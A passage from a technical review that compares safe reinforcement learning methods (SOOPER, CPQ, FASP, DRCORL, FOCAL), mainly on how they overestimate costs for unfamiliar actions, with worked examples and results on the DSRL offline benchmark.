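SOOPER also limits how much caution can reduce exploration. When it trains the policy in its learned model, it adds a reward for uncertain actions, so the agent seeks places where new data would help. If an action would make the prior policy take over, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives, as reward, an estimate of the return that the prior policy would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid such actions when it can do better than the prior policy. In tests on two tasks, the prior policy took over less often as training went on.

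### How these methods compare with CSC's rule

| | CSC | Ensemble of cost critics | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for caution | The policy chooses an action more often than it appears in the buffer | The critics' estimates differ | The models' predictions differ |
| When caution fades | When the buffer matches the policy | As the critics converge | As the models converge |
| Extra computing | More sampled actions for one critic | Usually three to six critics | Several models and simulated episodes |
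| Main weakness | Can inflate the risk of well-tested actions | Misses errors that all the critics share | Misses errors that all the models share, and needs a safe prior policy |

Caution fades only if the networks keep learning. Kwon and colleagues keep their critics frozen, so new experience affects the critics' estimates only through the recent history. When the point robot continued for 100 episodes, well beyond the history length used in training, its cost per episode rose from 1.7 in the 20th episode to 11.5 in the last, and its return fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

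The extra computation is often manageable. CAL's results changed little with the number of critics, although using more critics helped on a harder task. SOOPER ran about as fast as other methods that learn a model, but all such methods have to train the model and simulate episodes with it.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. In an ensemble like CAL's, the critics start from different weights but all learn from the same data, so their disagreement does not fully reflect chance in the data. Suppose a step carries a 10% risk of a fall, and a robot has taken it ten times. There is a 35% chance that the robot has not fallen yet. If it hasn't, all the critics will learn that the step is safe, and the margin will shrink towards 0. Giving each critic a different random sample of the data would not help, because no sample would contain a fall. CSC's rule would still raise the estimate if the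 policy now chose the step more often than it appears in the buffer.

This kind of failure is most likely when costs are rare. On one navigation task with sparse costs, CAL's bound did not overestimate cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from so few signals. When COP-Q's safety signal recorded only whether the robot was still upright, the critics' safety estimates became too similar to give a stable measure of uncertainty. COP-Q was no safer than independent double-Q in that case, and its training was particularly unstable with the hopper and the humanoid. CSC's usual 0/1 failure signal is also sparse, so good results for ensembles with graded costs may not carry over to the robot and the hole.

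Some researchers prefer ensembles because they expect CQL to reduce reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on learning from recorded data, makes this argument and uses an upper confidence bound on cost instead. But the experiments on CAL, COP-Q, SOOPER and the Q-Barrier shield do not include a CQL-style penalty on cost. The closest comparison is still in the CSC paper, where CSC reached low failure rates earlier than a safety critic made of 20 networks.

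## Does the idea work when the agent learns only from recorded data?

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded steps and acts only once training is over. Kumar and colleagues designed CQL for this setting, where a penalty on unfamiliar actions is more suitable than in CSC's setting, where the agent acts as it learns. An agent that acts during training eventually discovers an underestimated risk by falling, but an offline agent can't discover it until deployment. The penalty's main drawback in CSC, that it blocks exploration, also disappears because an offline agent doesn't explore.

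The remaining drawback is that overestimates become permanent. *Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2024) makes this point about rewards, explaining that feedback from the environment reduces an online agent's errors, while an offline agent gets no such feedback. In the earlier example of a safe passage that makes up 1% of the buffer, an online robot could make the passage its main route after four refreshes of the buffer. With fixed records, the policy can never propose the passage in more than 2.8% of crossings, however safe it is.

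Lagrangian methods also lose the ability to correct λ with costs measured over new episodes. If the critic underestimates cost, λ falls and no new measurements can raise it again.

### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

The simplest approach is to add a multiplier to an existing offline algorithm. BCQ-Lag does this with BCQ, which learns to generate actions like the recorded ones and lets the policy adjust them slightly. BEAR-Lag uses BEAR, which penalises the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones.

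Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) object in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that staying close to the recorded data can conflict with staying within the safety limit. If a reckless policy produced half the data, a policy that matches the data will act recklessly half the time. Training only on the safe half avoids this conflict but discards the most rewarding steps.

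Their own method, CPQ, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe and otherwise leaves the policy free to differ from the records. It works as follows:

1. Train a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) on the recorded actions. This network compresses each action into a short code and reconstructs the action from it. Training keeps the codes of recorded actions close to a standard bell curve.
2. For each recorded state in a batch, draw several actions from the current policy and encode them. Label an action as out-of-distribution if its code differs from the bell curve by more than a set KL divergence.
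3. Update the cost critic with the usual squared error, minus α times the average estimated cost of the labelled actions.
4. Update the reward critic, counting the value of the next action as zero if its estimated cost exceeds the limit.
5. Change the policy to increase its estimated reward, again counting actions over the limit as zero.

Step 3 differs from CSC's rule because it leaves the policy's familiar actions alone. Xu and colleagues argue that copying CQL directly would inflate the cost of well-recorded actions whenever the policy chose them. For a table-based critic, one CPQ update gives

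Q_C = y + (α/2) · ν/π_b,

where ν is the action's share among the labelled actions and π_b is its share in the records. This shift is never negative, so it can't make a dangerous recorded action look safe, as CSC's rule can.

The overestimate still spreads to recorded actions through the Bellman update. Suppose a recorded step leads to a state where the critic gives half of the policy's proposed actions an inflated cost of 15 and the other half a correct cost of 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step's target is 0.99 × 8.5 ≈ 8.4, although its true cost may be about 2.

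The program sets α automatically, raising it while the average estimate for the labelled actions is below 1.5 times the cost limit. Bista describes a similar option for CQL, although designers often fix α between 1 and 10 instead. Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough α lifts the labelled actions' estimates to the limit, but their proof assumes that each of these actions occurs at least occasionally in the records. It doesn't cover an action with no record, for which ν/π_b would require dividing by zero.

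### What zeroed values do to the reward estimates

In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues found that the ordinary Lagrangian objective worked poorly with their distorted cost critic. CPQ therefore uses the cost estimate only as a pass-or-fail test, which moves the distortion into the reward critic.

Suppose a step earns a reward of 1 and takes the robot to a junction with two safe routes. The policy chooses a recorded corridor worth 10 half the time and an unrecorded passage worth 12 the other half, so the correct target for the step is 1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.89. If the passage fails the cost test, its value is counted as zero and the target drops to 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The robot will then prefer any other route worth 6 or more. The target rises to 10.9 once the policy learns to take only the corridor, but the robot still misses the extra 2 it would have earned from the passage.

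Zero is a pessimistic value only if rewards are positive, as the paper's theory assumes. If the robot instead loses a point every second, the corridor might be worth −10. The rejected passage would score higher, at 0, so training would steer the robot towards the action that failed the test.

The test also can't rank actions in a state where all of them exceed the limit. It counts each as zero, so it doesn't steer the policy toward the least dangerous one.

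Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated running robots, using joint torque as the cost. Half of the two million recorded steps came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while keeping within the cost limit. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the CVAE mislabelling familiar actions as unfamiliar.

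### A larger benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested these methods on 38 tasks. Its benchmark, DSRL, has 21 tasks from Safety Gymnasium, eight from the similar Bullet Safety Gym, and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Rewards are normalised so that 0 is the lowest recorded return for the task and 1 is the highest. Costs are divided by the cost limit, so a policy passes if its normalised cost is at most 1.

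The table gives average normalised reward and cost, with reward first. BC-Safe simply imitates the recorded episodes that met the limit.

| | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 of 38 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 of 38 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 of 38 |
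| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 of 38 |

CPQ met the limit more often than either Lagrangian method, but in 14 of the 20 cases where it did so, its normalised reward was 0.04 or less. Imitating safe episodes earned a higher average reward than CPQ in all three groups. It also kept the average cost within the limit in all three, while CPQ did so only in MetaDrive. CPQ did well on both reward and cost in some tasks, such as Bullet Safety Gym's car-circling task, where it scored 0.71 at a third of the permitted cost. BCQ-Lag scored 0.63 on the same task at almost twice the limit.

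CPQ also took too much risk on some tasks and was too cautious on others. On one task, where a car must press the correct button among hazards, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. In the driving tasks, it incurred almost no cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded episode. Liu and colleagues saw both problems in the Lagrangian methods too, and attribute them to inaccurate cost estimates, which make the penalty negligible when they are too low and the policy too cautious when they are too high. Deliberately overestimating the cost of some actions evidently doesn't prevent underestimates for others.

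Bad records can cause such underestimates. When Liu and colleagues relabelled some high-cost episodes as low-cost and rewarding, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose on the Safety Gymnasium tasks. A penalty on unfamiliar actions can't help here, because the misleading actions are in the records.

The pass counts are somewhat generous because each figure averages runs under three cost limits. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, an agent that always incurred a cost of 15 would break the strictest limit but still pass, with an average normalised cost of 0.875.

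### FASP: a floor for cost and a ceiling for reward

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) extends the penalty to actions that are familiar but dangerous. Its method, FASP, first scores each recorded step by how soon a violation follows. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a violation ten steps later gives a score of 0.60. A step counts as unsafe if its score is above 0.5, meaning that a violation follows within about 14 steps.

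FASP then uses a CVAE to generate new pairs of states and actions. A classifier trained on the scores picks out the unsafe ones. To find unfamiliar pairs, FASP conditions the CVAE on costs and scores outside the recorded range and keeps the pairs that the CVAE reconstructs badly. While the critics train, FASP pushes the average estimated cost of the unsafe and unfamiliar pairs up to at least ε_cost and their average estimated reward down to at most a set ceiling. The policy trains with an ordinary Lagrangian multiplier.

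Tao and colleagues derive how large the penalty weight, λ_c, must be to reach the floor. If g is the gap between the floor and a pair's true expected cost, the condition amounts to

λ_c ≥ 2 · max over pairs of (d_D/d_G) · [g(s,a) − γ · average g(s′,a′)].

Here d_D is the pair's share of the recorded data and d_G is its share of the generated pairs. A pair that is common in the recorded data needs a larger weight because the squared error limits increases in its estimate more strongly. The term in square brackets is smaller when the pairs that follow also have gaps, because the Bellman update passes their overestimates back to the current pair.

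Suppose the floor is 10 and every pair has a true cost of 2, so each gap is 8. At γ = 0.99 the bracket is 0.08, and a weight of 0.16 is enough for pairs that are equally common in both sets. If the pairs that follow have no gap, the weight must be 16. In practice the program raises λ_c while the average estimate is below the floor, which ensures that the average reaches the floor but not that each pair's estimate does. The derivation also has the same flaw as CPQ's, since it divides by the pair's share of the records.

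The reward ceiling is less well justified. The proof treats it as a reward per step, but the training rule applies it to the whole estimated return. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and a violation follows within 14 steps, the condition puts the ceiling at about −1.15. A safe action could have a return of −100, so an unsafe action capped at the ceiling could still be rated far higher. The printed loss also has the wrong sign, probably because of a misprint. As written, it would raise the reward estimates of dangerous state-action pairs, which contradicts the text.

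On nine DSRL tasks, FASP met the cost limit every time, with an average reward of 0.72 and an average cost of 0.08. CPQ met the limit on five tasks, with an average reward of 0.16. BCQ-Lag had a slightly higher average reward than FASP, 0.76, but never met the limit.

FASP may not have been tested under the same cost limits as the methods it is compared with. On five of the nine tasks, the figures for CPQ, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, who averaged over three cost limits. Tao and colleagues don't state the limits for FASP. They also didn't run FASP without its floor or its ceiling, so its success could come from the safety scores or the generated data instead.

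They did vary the score above which a step counts as unsafe, and this shows how strongly the result depends on the amount of caution:

| Unsafe above a score of | Car circling, reward / cost | Ant running, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

At the strictest setting, the four-legged "ant" never broke its speed limit and earned no reward. An online agent could start with a strict setting and loosen it as it learned, but the designer of an offline agent has to choose the setting without seeing how the policy behaves, unless a simulator is available.

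### A diffusion model and an upper bound on cost

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), another version of *Don't Trade Off Safety*, presents DRCORL, a method that relies mainly on staying close to the recorded behaviour. DRCORL trains a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, to imitate that behaviour. It then trains a simpler and faster policy with a penalty for differing from the model.

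DRCORL chooses the goal of each update by comparing an ensemble's upper confidence bound on cost with the cost limit. If the bound is well below the limit, the update increases reward. If it is well above, the update reduces cost. When the bound is near the limit, DRCORL averages the reward and cost update directions after removing the part of each that conflicts with the other.

Guo and colleagues argue that conservative Q-learning (CQL) prevents underestimated costs "at the cost of learning sub-optimal policies". Work on rewards gives the general complaint some support. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats CQL's excessive pessimism as a problem, and changes the critic's target to reduce it. But Guo and colleagues don't test their claim experimentally, and their own cost critic starts with a CQL-style penalty, which raises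 the estimated cost of the policy's actions during pretraining. DRCORL therefore combines the two kinds of caution, and without a test that removes either one, its results can't show which is better.

On four running tasks with a cost limit of 10, DRCORL met the limit every time, with rewards between 0.68 and 0.88. CPQ met it on three, but its rewards on two of those were −1.01 and 0.08. BEAR-Lag met it on two and BCQ-Lag on one.

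### Results in late 2026

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest comparison, covering 26 DSRL tasks under strict limits of 5 or 10. Its method, FOCAL, builds on FISOR, an earlier method that estimates whether any policy could avoid all future violations from a given state. If so, the policy learns to increase reward there. Otherwise, it learns to reduce violations. This guides the agent in the dangerous states where CPQ values every action at zero.

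FOCAL deals with unfamiliar actions mostly by avoiding them. Its critics compute their targets only from recorded actions, so no target depends on a guess about an untried one, and its policy stays close to the recorded actions. In deployment, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, discards those that its "hazard critic" rates as unsafe, and takes the most rewarding of the rest. If all 16 are rated unsafe, it takes the least hazardous candidate. The hazard estimate is the higher of two critics' estimates, which is mildly cautious but adds no special penalty for unfamiliar actions.

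The table compares the three later studies. Each cell gives the number of tasks on which the method met the limit, followed by its average reward and cost.

| | Guo and colleagues, 4 tasks | Tao and colleagues, 9 tasks | Keswani and colleagues, 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 1 (0.92 / 21.8) | 0 (0.76 / 8.35) | 1 (0.60 / 10.2) |
| BEAR-Lag | 2 (0.24 / 57.3) | 2 (0.47 / 5.69) | not tested |
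| CPQ | 3 (0.09 / 3.92) | 5 (0.16 / 2.70) | 12 (0.09 / 5.69) |
| FISOR | not tested | 8 (0.48 / 0.25) | 26 (0.36 / 0.25) |
| The study's own method | 4 (0.79 / 0.50) | 9 (0.72 / 0.08) | 26 (0.46 / 0.43) |

In the newest study, CPQ earned a reward of zero or less in all 12 of its successes. FISOR and FOCAL met every limit and still earned a moderate reward, so an offline agent doesn't need a CQL-style cost penalty to be safe without being useless. FASP's results suggest that a good method can also include such a penalty.

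A pass in this table means the average over training runs was within the limit. On one of the car tasks, FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs. Since costs can't be negative, at least one run must have exceeded the limit, probably reaching nearly twice the limit.

The baselines' results also vary greatly between papers. For CPQ on the one-legged hopper, with a cost limit of 10, Guo and colleagues report a reward of 0.57 and a cost of 0, while Keswani and colleagues report a reward of 0.25 and a cost of 15 times the limit. Differences in code, tuning or random seeds can apparently move CPQ from zero cost to far above the limit on the same task, so a new method's lead over CPQ in any single paper is weak evidence about the penalty itself.
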